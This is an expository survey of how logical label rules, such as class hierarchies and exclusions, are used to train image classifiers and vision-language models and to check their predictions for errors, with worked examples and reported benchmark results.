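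The ANIMALS rules connect each main class to several features. Under one rule, a bird that is a good flier is an albatross. A network that mistakes an albatross for an ostrich breaks this rule if it still predicts "bird" and "good flier". Its predictions can satisfy the rules only if it also gets at least one of the features wrong. Fewer errors are consistent with a rule set of this kind, because a consistent error has to include more simultaneous mistakes.

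The richness of the rules may not fully explain the difference between the two sets. The CIFAR-100 networks were much less accurate and had higher violation scores on ordinary images, so the threshold had to be higher. Melacci and colleagues give this as the main reason for the lower rejection rates on CIFAR-100.

PASCAL-Part also has a rich set of rules, but there the check helped networks trained on the rules less than it helped networks that were not. Melacci and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising small parts of objects. If a network trained with the penalty wrongly detects a handlebar in an unlabelled image, it can break the rule that handlebars belong to bicycles or motorbikes. Training can repair this by raising the score for "bicycle" instead of lowering the score for "handlebar". The network then makes two wrong predictions that together satisfy the rule.

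### Tests with missing and wrong rules

The image sets differ in many ways besides their rules, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. Melacci and colleagues ran a cleaner test that used only ANIMALS and varied only the rules, training new networks for each version. The full rule set has 16 if-then rules, of which seven mention mammals and five mention birds. They removed the mammal rules, the bird rules or both.

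On altered images, the check worked better with more rules. Even the smallest set, with four if-then rules left, gave better results than no check. This supports the idea that richer rules expose more errors, at least for images altered without regard to the rules.

The researchers also made three faulty versions of the rule set. In the first, they made four rules wrong by changing their conditions or conclusions. In the second, they kept the original rules and added four wrong ones. In the third, they loosened four rules by adding an incorrect alternative to the conclusion. For example, the rule that a white hoofed animal with black stripes is a zebra became the rule that such an animal is a zebra or a tiger.

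Training on any of the faulty rule sets lowered the networks' accuracy. The check still improved the results on altered images, though somewhat less than with the correct rules. It adds up the violations of all the rules, so the correct rules partly offset the faulty ones. Adding wrong rules did more harm than changing existing ones.

The loosened rules did the most damage, even though they are still true. Every animal that satisfies "zebra" also satisfies "zebra or tiger", so a correct prediction never breaks the loosened rule. But the rule no longer flags a zebra that the network calls a tiger. All four loosened rules had main classes in their conclusions, which partly explains the large effect.

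With all three sets of faulty rules, the check worked better on networks that had not been trained on them. A network that has learned a wrong rule tends to make errors that satisfy the rule, so the check misses them. Together with the PASCAL-Part result, this is a reason to use doubtful rules only for checking.

### A classifier with only legal outputs

A penalty discourages violations but does not prevent them. The probability model that Deng and colleagues built on the HEX graph gives every illegal labelling a probability of zero. A network first produces a score *s* for each label. The weight of a legal labelling is the product of eˢ over the labels that are on, and its probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all legal labellings. The probability of a label is the sum of the probabilities of all legal labellings that include it.

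Take the opening example, with raw probabilities of 0.9 for husky, 0.2 for dog and 0.8 for cat. A single yes-or-no output with probability *p* has eˢ = *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 9, 0.25 and 4. The three labels have four legal labellings:

| Legal labelling | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.13 |
| cat | 4 | 0.53 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| dog and husky | 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 | 0.30 |

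The probabilities are now 0.53 for cat, 0.33 for dog and 0.30 for husky, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the answer "cat", which obeys the rules. If the animal is a cat, the model has corrected a mistake. If it is a husky, all three answers are wrong, compared with two before, and the output no longer breaks a rule, so a rule check would not detect the errors. In practice the developer trains the network through this calculation, so the raw scores would be different, but the output would still obey the rules.

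This model's probabilities always obey the rules, so applying a threshold of 0.5 or above cannot produce a violation. Checking the resulting predictions against the same graph therefore cannot reveal the model's mistakes, however many it makes.

### The constraint layer

Summing over legal labellings can be slow when labels overlap heavily. In *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, Eleonora Giunchiglia and Thomas Lukasiewicz handle inclusion rules more simply by adding a last layer that replaces each label's score with the highest score among that label and all its subclasses. A superclass then never scores lower than one of its subclasses, so the predictions satisfy the inclusion rules at any threshold.

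Suppose a network gives an animal in a photograph these scores:

| Label | Raw score | After the layer | Truth if it is a husky | Truth if it is a wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.7 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.9 | yes | no |
| Husky | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes | no |

With a threshold of 0.5, the raw answers are "animal", "husky" and "not a dog", which violates the rule that every husky is a dog. The layer removes the violation by raising the score for dog to 0.9. If the animal is a husky, this fixes the only error. If it is a wolf, "husky" was already wrong, and the layer adds a second error by changing "not a dog" to "dog".

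The opposite correction would lower the husky score to 0.2 to match the dog score. That would be right for the wolf but wrong for the husky.

The layer does not enforce exclusion rules. If the same network had also given "cat" a score of 0.8, the corrected answers would include both "dog" and "cat". Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz extend the method to rules of the form "if these labels are on and those are off, then this label is on". Their layer satisfies such rules by adding labels, whereas resolving a clash between "dog" and "cat" means removing one. An inclusion check is useless for a network with this layer, but the network can still fail an exclusion check.

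Training with the layer requires a change to the loss. Suppose the photograph shows a beagle, and the raw scores are 0.1 for dog and 0.3 for husky. The layer raises the dog output to 0.3 to match husky. Raising the husky score would then reduce an ordinary loss, because the improvement in the dog output outweighs the added penalty for the false "husky". Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz change the loss so that a subclass score can count toward its superclass only when the subclass label is correct. For the beagle, training then raises the dog score and lowers the husky score.

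They tested the method on 20 datasets, mostly about the functions of genes, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. The method scored higher than every competing method on 17 of the 20. The median margin over the best competing method was only 0.004, though on images of diatoms the area rose from 0.530 to 0.758.

A second comparison, on eight of the gene datasets, isolates the effect of the training method. The same basic network had an average area of 0.244 when the layer was applied only after ordinary training, 0.242 when it trained with the layer but kept the ordinary loss, and 0.264 when it trained with both the layer and the new loss. The outputs obeyed the rules in all three cases, so the improvement came from the new loss, which teaches the network when to rely on the rules.

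### Checking the scores before correction

The check relies on violations, and a correction that removes them all leaves none in the final output. A developer can still check the raw scores inside the system before correcting them. How well this works depends on whether the correction was part of training.

If the developer applies the correction only after ordinary training, the raw scores are those of an ordinary network and can be checked in the same way. The corrected answers can give far less warning of errors while being hardly more accurate. Wu and colleagues used an automatic step that fills each empty group with one of its options. For the ordinarily trained network, this lowered the violation rate on the unlabelled faces from 40.9 to 1.8 per cent, but average accuracy on the labelled photographs rose only from 79.2 to about 80 per cent.

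A raw violation proves that at least one raw answer was wrong, but the correction may have fixed it, as it did for the husky. The lower bound on the error rate therefore applies only to the raw answers.

If the correction is part of training, the raw scores lose much of their meaning. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz describe how a network can *delegate* a superclass to one of its subclasses. Since the layer copies a high husky score to dog, the network doesn't have to learn a high dog score for huskies. The raw scores then break the inclusion rule even when the final answers are right.

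They measured this with a small artificial problem in which the subclass was one rectangle and the superclass was that rectangle plus a second one. The network never delegated when the first rectangle lay inside the second, delegated for 85 per cent of the subclass's points when the two partly overlapped, and delegated for all of them when the two were separate. In the last case, every member of the subclass had raw scores in the wrong order, so a check on those scores would have flagged them all. The HEX model may have a similar problem, because a high husky score can make up for a low dog score in the weight of "dog and husky".

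The evidence for checking raw scores is therefore indirect. Kirchheim and colleagues' primate experiment supports the check for networks that never trained on the rules, since the predicted species was wrong much more often when the answers broke a rule. A direct test would compare how often the corrected answers are wrong when the raw scores break a rule and when they do not. Wu and colleagues' face experiment cannot provide this comparison, because the faces on which they counted violations had no labels.

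A developer who wants to keep checking predictions against the rules can leave the layer out of training and apply it only to the finished network. On the eight gene datasets, this would have lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by about 0.02.

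## How often current vision-language models break class hierarchies

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test vision-language models with one question about the same photograph at each level of a taxonomy. They report accuracy rather than violation rates, but their figures imply a minimum violation rate, which is high for most models.

### How the studies pose the questions

Tan and colleagues built about a million questions such as "What is this plant's order?", each with four options from the same level of the hierarchy. One option is correct, and the other three are the wrong labels that SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, rated most similar to the photograph.

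The questions cover six taxonomies. Two come from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and have six levels each, one covering 4,271 plant species and the other 5,388 animal species. A third has 200 kinds of bird on four levels. The other three cover food, animals in ImageNet, and artefacts in ImageNet. Tan and colleagues tested ten open vision-language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and four models that compare the image with the text of each label instead of answering in words. Later studies have reused the iNaturalist and bird questions to test new training methods.

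### Two measures of accuracy

*Leaf accuracy* is the share of images for which the most specific label is right. *Hierarchical consistent accuracy*, or HCA, is the share for which the label at every level is right. Suppose a model answers three questions about each of five photographs, all of which show huskies:

| Photograph | Class | Kind | Breed | Leaf right | Every level right | Breaks a rule |
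|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mammal | dog | husky | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | mammal | cat | husky | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | mammal | dog | beagle | no | no | no |
| 4 | bird | owl | barn owl | no | no | no |
| 5 | mammal | cat | beagle | no | no | yes |

Leaf accuracy is 40 per cent, HCA is 20 per cent and the violation rate is 40 per cent. Despite its name, HCA measures how often the answers are right at every level, not whether they agree with each other. The answers for photograph 4 break no rule, because a barn owl is an owl and an owl is a bird, but they are wrong at every level. Subtracting HCA from 100 per cent gives the share of photographs with at least one wrong answer, which is 80 per cent here.

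Leaf accuracy minus HCA is the share of images with a correct leaf label and at least one wrong label above it. These predictions are all violations, because the correct leaf implies the correct label at every higher level, and the model chose a different label for at least one level. The violation rate is therefore at least this share and at most the true error rate. In the example, these limits are 20 and 80 per cent.

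The lower limit leaves out violations in which the model gets the leaf label wrong, as with photograph 5. The four-option format causes some of these violations. If a model mistakes a gibbon for a baboon, the question about the animal's family may not offer the baboon's family, so the model cannot answer consistently. When the model gets the leaf right, it can always answer consistently because every question includes the correct label.

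The limit also assumes that the options at each level exclude one another. Li and colleagues, who described the toyon example, left out the ImageNet taxonomies partly because their options overlap. One question about a desktop computer offers "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment", but only "machine" is marked correct. GPT-4o's leaf accuracy on ImageNet artefacts is 58 points above its HCA, but many of the apparent violations behind that gap may not break any true rule.

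### Results for the strongest and weakest models

The table shows Tan and colleagues' results on two of the biological taxonomies, in per cent. "Gap" is the lowest possible violation rate, calculated as leaf accuracy minus HCA. BioCLIP 2 matches images with labels and was trained specifically on images of living things.

| Model | Animals: leaf | Animals: HCA | Animals: gap | Birds: leaf | Birds: HCA | Birds: gap |
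|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 26.5 | 4.5 | 21.9 | 44.2 | 11.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.7 | 32.4 | 19.3 | 67.6 | 57.3 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.2 | 35.7 | 18.5 | 75.0 | 66.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 63.8 | 43.0 | 20.8 | 87.3 | 82.0 | 5.3 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 95.9 | 41.8 | 54.1 | 92.9 | 55.8 | 37.1 |

GPT-4o made at least one error on 57 per cent of the animal photographs and broke an exclusion or inclusion rule on at least 21 per cent, so a rule check would have caught more than a third of the photographs with errors. For birds, the share caught would have been at least 29 per cent.

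The size of the gap is a poor measure of how good a model is. On animals, it is nearly the same for GPT-4o as for LLaVA-OV-7B, the weakest of the open models. Random guessing among four options gives a leaf accuracy of 25 per cent, so LLaVA-OV-7B probably guessed most of the species it got right, and there was little reason for its answers at the other levels to agree with those guesses.

For a user who cares only about the species, a rule check raises a false alarm whenever it rejects a correct species answer. BioCLIP 2 named the right species for 96 per cent of the animals, but a rule check would reject more than half of those correct answers. These false alarms would make up at least 93 per cent of all the images rejected.

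The format of the questions also affects the results. When Tan and colleagues replaced the confusing options with random ones, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's leaf accuracy on plants rose from 42 to 94 per cent, but the gap stayed at about 24 points. In a test on birds, they turned each option into a separate yes-or-no question, which is closer to how a multi-label classifier works. They counted a level as right only if the model answered "yes" to the correct option and no other. The same model's gap grew from 22 to 35 points.

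### Newer models and open-ended answers

The newest proprietary model with an HCA score in these studies is GPT-4o, from 2024. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models, some released in 2026, on 100,000 photographs of living things. The models had to name each organism at eight levels, without options to choose from. Average accuracy fell from 72.5 per cent for the phylum to 24.7 per cent for the genus and 12.3 per cent for the scientific name. Accuracy on common names rose from 3.9 per cent without options to 64.5 per cent when the models chose from four.

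Rayeed and colleagues score each level separately, which hides most violations, but some can be inferred from the scores. If a model is right more often about a narrow level than a broader one on the same images, some of its answers must pair a right narrow label with a wrong broad one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 67.3 per cent on order and 50.4 per cent on class, the broader level. The order questions leave out reptiles, which are a tenth of the images. Even if the model got every reptile's class wrong, its class score on the other images would be at most 56 per cent. It therefore gave the right order but a class answer that did not match the reference label for at least 11 per cent of those images.

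A model can identify an animal correctly and still give a class that doesn't match the reference taxonomy. For example, the taxonomy has split the class "Reptilia" into four, so strict scoring marks "Reptilia" wrong for a lizard. A rule check that used the same taxonomy would also flag this answer.

Open-ended answers can also contain errors that are detectable without a hierarchy. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026), 5.9 to 9.6 per cent of answers named a species or genus that does not exist. Comparing the answers with a list of known names would catch these, but most wrong answers named a real species.

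### Missing knowledge or failure to use it

Tan and colleagues argue that the language model inside each open vision-language model causes the hierarchy errors because it has too little knowledge of the taxonomy. To test this, they replaced the photograph with the name of the species and asked the same questions at the higher levels. A model with enough knowledge of the taxonomy should get every level right.

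The table compares the results for animals with the same models' results on photographs. The last column, HCA divided by leaf accuracy, is the share of photographs with a correct leaf label that the model also labeled correctly at every other level.

| Model | Every level right, given the species name | Every level right, when it chose the right species from a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 11.6% | 17.1% |
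| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.9% | 67.3% |

Missing knowledge could explain most of the two smaller models' violations, since they do about as badly when given the species' name as when given its photograph. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot explain GPT-4o's violations. Lucky guesses account for only part of GPT-4o's drop. If it guessed at random whenever it did not recognise a species, about 12 of its 64 points of leaf accuracy would come from luck. But even if every lucky guess came with a wrong label at a higher level, GPT-4o would have every level right for only 83 per cent of the species it recognised.

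Other tests by Tan and colleagues suggest that even the smaller models hold more information than their answers show. Simple classifiers that read Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal activity identified the levels more accurately and consistently than the model's own answers did. Similar classifiers recovered the higher levels almost perfectly from the language model's activity when it processed only a species name. Adding the full bird taxonomy to the prompt lowered the model's HCA on photographs from 43.7 to 32.5 per cent, perhaps because the long prompt drew attention away from the image.

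*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compares seven language models with vision-language models built on top of them, using text-only questions. In most pairs, the two models did about equally well when asked directly whether, for example, a cat is an animal. When the questions described a scene in words and asked about an object in it by a broader name, such as "canine" for a dog, the vision-language model did better in six of the seven pairs. The internal representations of the categories were also nearly the same within each pair, so Qin and colleagues conclude that training on images mainly improves how a model uses taxonomic knowledge it already has.

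The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Qin and colleagues tested everyday categories, while Tan and colleagues' species questions require knowledge of the families and orders of thousands of plants and animals. A model may well identify a dog as a mammal but fail to give the family of an obscure shrub. Qin and colleagues also used no images, so their tests cannot show why a model that answers taxonomy questions correctly in text contradicts the taxonomy when it labels a photograph.

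*MYOPIA* (2026) applies the same distinction to other kinds of image. It asks a model a tree of questions about a class, giving it either the image or only the class name, and compares the answers. Given only the names of German traffic signs, GPT-4o answered every question on the path correctly for just 17 of the 43 types, so some of its failures on signs come from missing knowledge. The difference between the two conditions was small for traffic signs and largest for handwritten digits, so the balance between missing knowledge and visual failure depends on the subject.

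### Training for consistency

Developers have tried to reduce these violations through training, without building the rules into the output. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their plant questions. Li and colleagues' method, VL-Taxon, trains the same model to name the species first, then use that name to answer the question about each level.

Two other methods shape the model's internal representations. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026) introduces TARA, which makes these representations more similar to those of a specialist biology model. The same researchers' *Learning Taxonomic Trees with Hierarchical Representation Regularization for Large Multimodal Models* (2026) introduces HiR², which adds a penalty that arranges them like the taxonomy. The table gives percentages before and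 after training. The HiR² row covers only the half of the animal species that the researchers used for training.

| Training | Test images | Leaf accuracy | HCA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on plant questions | plants | 41.6 → 47.7 | 17.7 → 29.3 | 23.9 → 18.3 |
| Fine-tuning on plant questions | animals | 41.3 → 45.0 | 19.4 → 23.4 | 21.9 → 21.6 |
| VL-Taxon, trained on plants | plants | 41.6 → 74.4 | 17.7 → 63.0 | 23.9 → 11.3 |
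| VL-Taxon, trained on plants | animals | 41.3 → 60.7 | 19.4 → 43.7 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| TARA | plants | 39.7 → 45.7 | 10.9 → 19.5 | 28.8 → 26.1 |
| TARA | animals | 40.3 → 49.2 | 16.7 → 24.0 | 23.6 → 25.1 |
| HiR² | animals | 39.0 → 41.4 | 15.9 → 18.1 | 23.1 → 23.3 |

Leaf accuracy and HCA both rose in every row, but the gap between them did not always shrink. With TARA on animals, leaf accuracy rose more than HCA, which raised the lowest possible violation rate.

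Training can also raise leaf accuracy while lowering HCA. In the HiR² experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data changed leaf accuracy from 39.0 to 40.4 per cent and HCA from 15.9 to 14.1. Naming the species first, as VL-Taxon does, mainly improves consistency. When Li and colleagues trained a version without that step, HCA on birds was 54.6 per cent instead of 60.7, while leaf accuracy was almost unchanged (71.1 instead of 70.9). However, if the model names the wrong species and then derives the other levels from it, the error is consistent across levels and therefore harder to detect by checking the answers against each other.

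Consistency learned on one kind of image may not carry over to another. Before settling on VL-Taxon, Li and colleagues trained a model on plants to list every level before answering. Its HCA rose from 18.0 to 57.5 per cent on plants but fell from 19.9 to 4.3 per cent on animals, because the model had learned to begin every list with "Plantae", the plant kingdom, and did the same for animals. Leaf accuracy on animals fell only from 41.8 to 38.5 per cent, so the gap between leaf accuracy and HCA, which reflects correct leaf labels paired with wrong higher levels, grew from 22 to 34 points.

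### Whether violations predict a wrong species

A rule check would reject a third of GPT-4o's correct species answers on animals. The check would help find wrong answers only if it rejected a larger share of them, and none of these studies reports that share. Measuring it fairly would require questions that still offer a consistent set of answers when the model picks the wrong species.

*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) comes closer, using scenes instead of a taxonomy. It checks whether a model's predicted scene could contain its predicted object, as a bedroom could contain a bed. The scene and object were compatible in 84 per cent of one model's answers. Another model, LLaVA, identified the correct scene for 65.6 per cent of images when it identified the object correctly and 41.8 per cent when it did not. Scene and object errors therefore tend to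 occur together, but this comparison does not test the compatibility check, because it groups images using their correct labels rather than by whether the model's two answers are compatible.

A model can score well overall and still contradict itself often. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) tests models with pairs of questions, one on whether a statement about an image is true and the other on whether its negation is true. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall scores and gave contradictory answers to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored near the top overall, but it gave contradictory answers to as many as 87 per cent of the pairs in one test.

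## Where the rules come from, and how far they can be trusted

A rule violation proves that a prediction is wrong only if the rule is true. Developers take rules from taxonomies, experts, label combinations in training data, or a trained model's past mistakes.

### Taxonomies and experts

The safest rules are true by definition. For example, traffic regulations specify the colour of each German road sign, and four classes are mutually exclusive if annotators are instructed to choose exactly one of them. A taxonomy such as WordNet supplies many more rules, but its hierarchy contains only inclusion rules.

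Deng and colleagues needed exclusion rules for 1,000 ImageNet classes and 820 broader ones. These form about 1.66 million pairs, far too many to check by hand, so they treated labels as "exclusive whenever possible", meaning that any two labels exclude each other unless they share a descendant. "Canine" and "domestic animal" get no exclusion rule because "dog" lies below both. A label counts as its own descendant here, so "dog" and "husky" do not exclude each other either.

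This is a reasonable default. Deng and colleagues argue that two labels picked at random from a dictionary will most likely be either exclusive or nested. The assumption fails when two labels classify the same things by different criteria. In WordNet, for example, the subclasses of "person" include "child", which concerns age, and "male" and "female", which concern sex. If the label set contains only these three labels and "person", no label is a subclass of any two of the three, so the assumption wrongly makes "child" exclude both "male" and "female".

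Adding the labels "boy" and "girl" should solve the problem only if the taxonomy has the right links, such as placing "boy" under both "child" and "male". Open English WordNet, a current edition of the database, lists 16 direct subclasses of "child", and neither "boy" nor "girl" is among them. Its entry for "boy" gives "male child" as a synonym but places "boy" under a different class. Unless some other label sits below both "child" and "male", the false rule remains.

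The assumption can also miss a rule that holds. In *The Missing Link*, a study of how labels relate across image datasets, Uijlings, Mensink and Ferrari (2022) note that "car" and "truck" share a descendant in WordNet, so the assumption produces no exclusion rule, even for a dataset whose annotators must choose one or the other. They also found that the names of two labels aren't enough to tell how the labels relate. A fitted carpet counts as "floor" in one dataset and as "rug" in another, but a wooden floor is only a "floor" and a doormat only a "rug". Someone who combines the two label sets and assumes that floors and rugs exclude each other will get false violations from fitted carpets.

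WordNet's inclusion links are not all reliable either. Gordon and Schubert, in *WordNet Hierarchy Axiomatization and the Mass–Count Distinction*, turned a sample of them into sentences of the form "every X is a Y" and rated each from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The average was 2.95, and about a quarter of the ratings were 5s. The sample deliberately included many links involving substances, events and named individuals, so these figures understate WordNet's reliability for image labels. Links between ordinary countable things, such as "every cat is a feline", averaged 1.47, though 10 of their 120 ratings were a 4 or a 5.

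Exclusion rules can expose some of these mistakes before anyone runs a network. WordNet 1.7 listed "adder", a machine that adds, under "calculator" in the sense of a person who calculates. *Lexical adaptation of WordNet 1.7* (phmartin.info) removes that link because "person" and "machine" exclude each other. This is the same problem as a dead label, and the consistency test for HEX graphs would find it.

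### Labels that never occur together

Another way to get exclusion rules is to declare two labels exclusive if no training example has both. This needs no taxonomy, and it would have avoided the rule between "child" and "male" in any dataset with enough boys. But a compatible pair can also be missing from the training data because it is rare. If two labels are both true of a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* random training examples contain no such input is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for 10,000 examples.

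| How often both labels are true | Expected number in training | Chance of a false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 | 82% |

One such rule does little harm, but a large label set can have many rare pairs. Suppose 1,000 legal pairs each occur once in 10,000 inputs. About 370 of them will be missing from the training data and become false rules. If no input contains two of these pairs, a network that labels everything correctly will still break a rule on about 3.7 per cent of new inputs.

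The training data cannot reveal these false rules, because no training example breaks them. They fail only on label combinations absent from the training data, which is where people most want a check. Suppose a developer trains a network on photographs from sled-dog races, where all the huskies are adults, and derives the rule that no husky is a puppy. A breeder then uses the network on photographs, 5 per cent of which show husky puppies. The better the network recognises these puppies, the more correct predictions the check flags as violations. A broken co-occurrence rule shows that the combination is new, which may be worth knowing, but not that the prediction is wrong.

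A developer can at least ignore absences that chance would easily explain. If 20 of 10,000 examples are huskies and 30 are puppies, we would expect only 0.06 husky puppies even if breed and age were unrelated, so finding none is uninformative. With 200 huskies and 300 puppies, we would expect 6, so finding none is good evidence that the two labels appear together less often than chance would predict in this data, but not that they can never appear together.

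*Hyperbolic Embedding Inference for Structured Multi-Label Prediction* (Xiong, Cochez and colleagues, 2022) added exclusion rules between siblings with no shared descendant. Other ways of deriving exclusions made no significant difference. But the rules were used to train networks, which were then tested on the same benchmark datasets. A pair of labels too rare to appear in the training half of a dataset will seldom appear in the test half, so this comparison is weak evidence about false alarms in a new setting.

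Some work on finding rules automatically also disregards unseen pairs. *An Integer Linear Programming Framework for Mining Constraints from Data* (2020) models pairwise relations only for label pairs that occur in the training set, and describes this as a convention. Its training set for this test had 10,000 examples, the same number as in the table.

### Rules learned from a model's mistakes

Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, start from a trained network and its errors on labelled images. The network gives each image one broad label and one narrow label, such as "tank" and "T-14", a type of tank. For each label, the method learns an *error detection rule* of this form:

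if the network assigns label *y*, and at least one of a set of conditions holds, then *y* is wrong.

The conditions are classifier outputs. One condition might be that the same network chose a particular label at the other level. Others come from a second, weaker network or from classifiers trained to recognise a single class.

For each label, the method looks for the set of conditions with the highest F1 score for detecting errors:

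F1 = 2 × errors caught / (images flagged + all images wrongly given the label)

Checking every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm adds one condition at a time. At each step it picks the condition that flags the fewest additional images for each additional error caught. It stops when no remaining condition catches any new errors, then returns the best set it built.

Suppose a network labels 100 images "tank" and 20 of those labels are wrong. Condition A flags 5 images, all of them errors, for an F1 score of 0.40. Condition B flags 12 more, of which 10 are errors, and raises the score to 0.81. Condition C flags another 20 but catches only 3 more errors, which lowers the score to 0.63, so the algorithm keeps only A and B.

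Some of the chosen conditions can be read as rules between labels. If "tank" is wrong whenever the network's narrow label is "BM-30", a type of artillery, then "tank" and "BM-30" appear to exclude each other. In Kricheli and colleagues' example, "T-14" conflicts with every broad class except "tank". Since the network must choose one broad class, this amounts to the inclusion rule that every T-14 is a tank.

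The method can also learn false rules. Suppose the network labels ten images as both "tank" and "T-64", but eight of them show vehicles that aren't tanks. The condition "T-64" then catches eight errors and raises two false alarms, so the algorithm may well keep it, even though every T-64 is a tank. The resulting rule is useful for finding this network's mistakes, but it is false as a statement about vehicles. Conversely, if the network never breaks a true rule in training, that rule catches no errors, so nothing leads the algorithm to learn it.

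Kricheli and colleagues tested the method on their own set of 9,444 photographs of military vehicles and on subsets of ImageNet (50 classes) and Open Images (36 classes). They compared it with an earlier rule-learning algorithm and with a neural network trained to predict errors. The new method had the highest balanced accuracy on all three sets, measured as the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted. On the ImageNet subset it scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 80.9 for the earlier algorithm and 72.9 for the neural network.

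Most of this success cannot come from rules between labels. Kricheli and colleagues also report how often the original network broke the true hierarchy. Dividing that figure by the share of images with a wrong narrow label gives the largest share of errors that a perfect set of hierarchy rules could have caught.

| Image set | Narrow label wrong | Hierarchy broken | Most errors the hierarchy could catch | Learned rules: balanced accuracy |
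|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 45.7% | 7.8% | 17% | 84.1% |
| ImageNet subset | 14.2% | 1.2% | 8% | 84.3% |
| Open Images subset | 42.3% | 3.0% | 7% | 66.6% |

A check that caught 17 per cent of errors and raised no false alarms would have a balanced accuracy of about 59 per cent. The rest must come mainly from the second network and the single-class classifiers.

When Kricheli and colleagues retrained the vehicle network with a penalty for breaking the recovered rules, its accuracy on narrow labels rose from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent, and the share of predictions that broke the hierarchy fell from 7.8 to 5.4 per cent. The gains on the other two datasets were smaller.

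To test the effect of noisy data, the researchers removed some narrow classes from the training labels, relabeled the affected images with the remaining classes, and retrained everything. They report that the method recovers most of the true rules, and that both rule recovery and error detection decline gradually as they remove more classes. This kind of noise scatters wrong examples among the remaining classes. The test doesn't cover annotators who all misunderstand a class in the same way, which could lead the method to learn a false rule.

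### Using learned rules in a new environment

A rule about one network's mistakes may stop working when the inputs change. Leiva and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Kricheli's, addressed this in their study of aerial images with mixed weather. They gave each of their six object detectors its own error detection rules, learned from that detector's training images.

The method chooses which detectors to trust for which classes, while keeping violations of the exclusion rule between classes (conflicts) below a chosen limit. It assigns a class to an object if a trusted detector predicts that class and no error rule rejects the prediction. If an object still has two classes at the end, the method keeps the more confident prediction.

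The exact version of the method had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on all 15 test sets. In one set dominated by a single, very intense weather condition, it reached 40 per cent accuracy, compared with 29 for the best single detector and 17 for a majority vote. Its average F1 score was 13.6 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best detector's. Removing the final confidence step made no difference to the exact version, but it cut the F1 score of a faster, approximate version by 10 to 17 per cent.

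In one detailed test, the method worked best with a conflict limit between 0.1 and 0.3. Leiva and colleagues found this range by measuring accuracy on labelled test images, which someone entering a new environment would not have.

*Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* presents the split between learned error rules and the exclusion rule as deliberate. The error rules capture everything specific to a scene, while the exclusion rule depends only on the task. If the weather changes, the error rules may become unreliable, but a conflict between two classes still proves that at least one detector is wrong.

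### Graded rules for categories with exceptions

Strict rules seem not to allow for the blurred edges of many categories. Deng and colleagues left open how to handle a relation such as "taxi is mostly yellow". *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models* addresses this with a model called pHEX. The original HEX model gives a forbidden combination of labels a weight of zero, whereas pHEX multiplies the weight it would otherwise have by a number *q* between 0 and 1. A *q* of 0 gives the strict rule, and a *q* of 1 removes the rule.

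Suppose a network's raw probabilities are 0.8 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog". The weights are then 1 for neither label, 4 for "cat" alone, 4 for "dog" alone and 16*q* for both. With the strict rule (*q* = 0), each label gets a probability of 0.44, so both fall below a threshold of 0.5. If *q* is 0.1, each label gets 0.53 and both pass. A graded rule thus lets strong evidence override it, so the outputs can again contain violations.

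The experiments support grading, but the blurriness of real categories is only part of the reason. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the specific labels of most ImageNet training images with broader ones, such as "dog" for a husky. Graded rules improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points when 90 per cent of the images had only the broader label, 3 points at 95 per cent and 8 points at 99 per cent. But these rules came from the WordNet hierarchy, which the researchers took to be correct. They attribute the gain to easier training, since strict rules can lock in early mistakes. The strongest graded rules could give lower accuracy than strict ones, probably because pHEX has to approximate its probabilities.

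Better evidence comes from tests in which the model had to identify classes from their attributes without having seen those classes in training. One dataset covers animals, and the other covers more general kinds of object, with attributes such as shape and material. The strength of each link between an attribute and a class could reflect how well the attribute fits the class. Rules with individual strengths beat graded rules with one shared strength by 2 percentage points on the animals and 1 on the other dataset, so the individual strengths contained useful information.

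Checking predictions against a graded rule requires subtracting the rule's rate of exceptions from the violation rate, as with the noise rate described earlier. The exception rate has to be measured, because *q* is not that rate. In the example above, *q* is 0.1 but the model gives "cat and dog" a probability of 0.15. If a rule fails for 1 per cent of inputs and the network breaks it on 5 per cent, at least four in five violations are real mistakes. If the network broke the rule on only 1 per cent of inputs, the violations could all be correct predictions.

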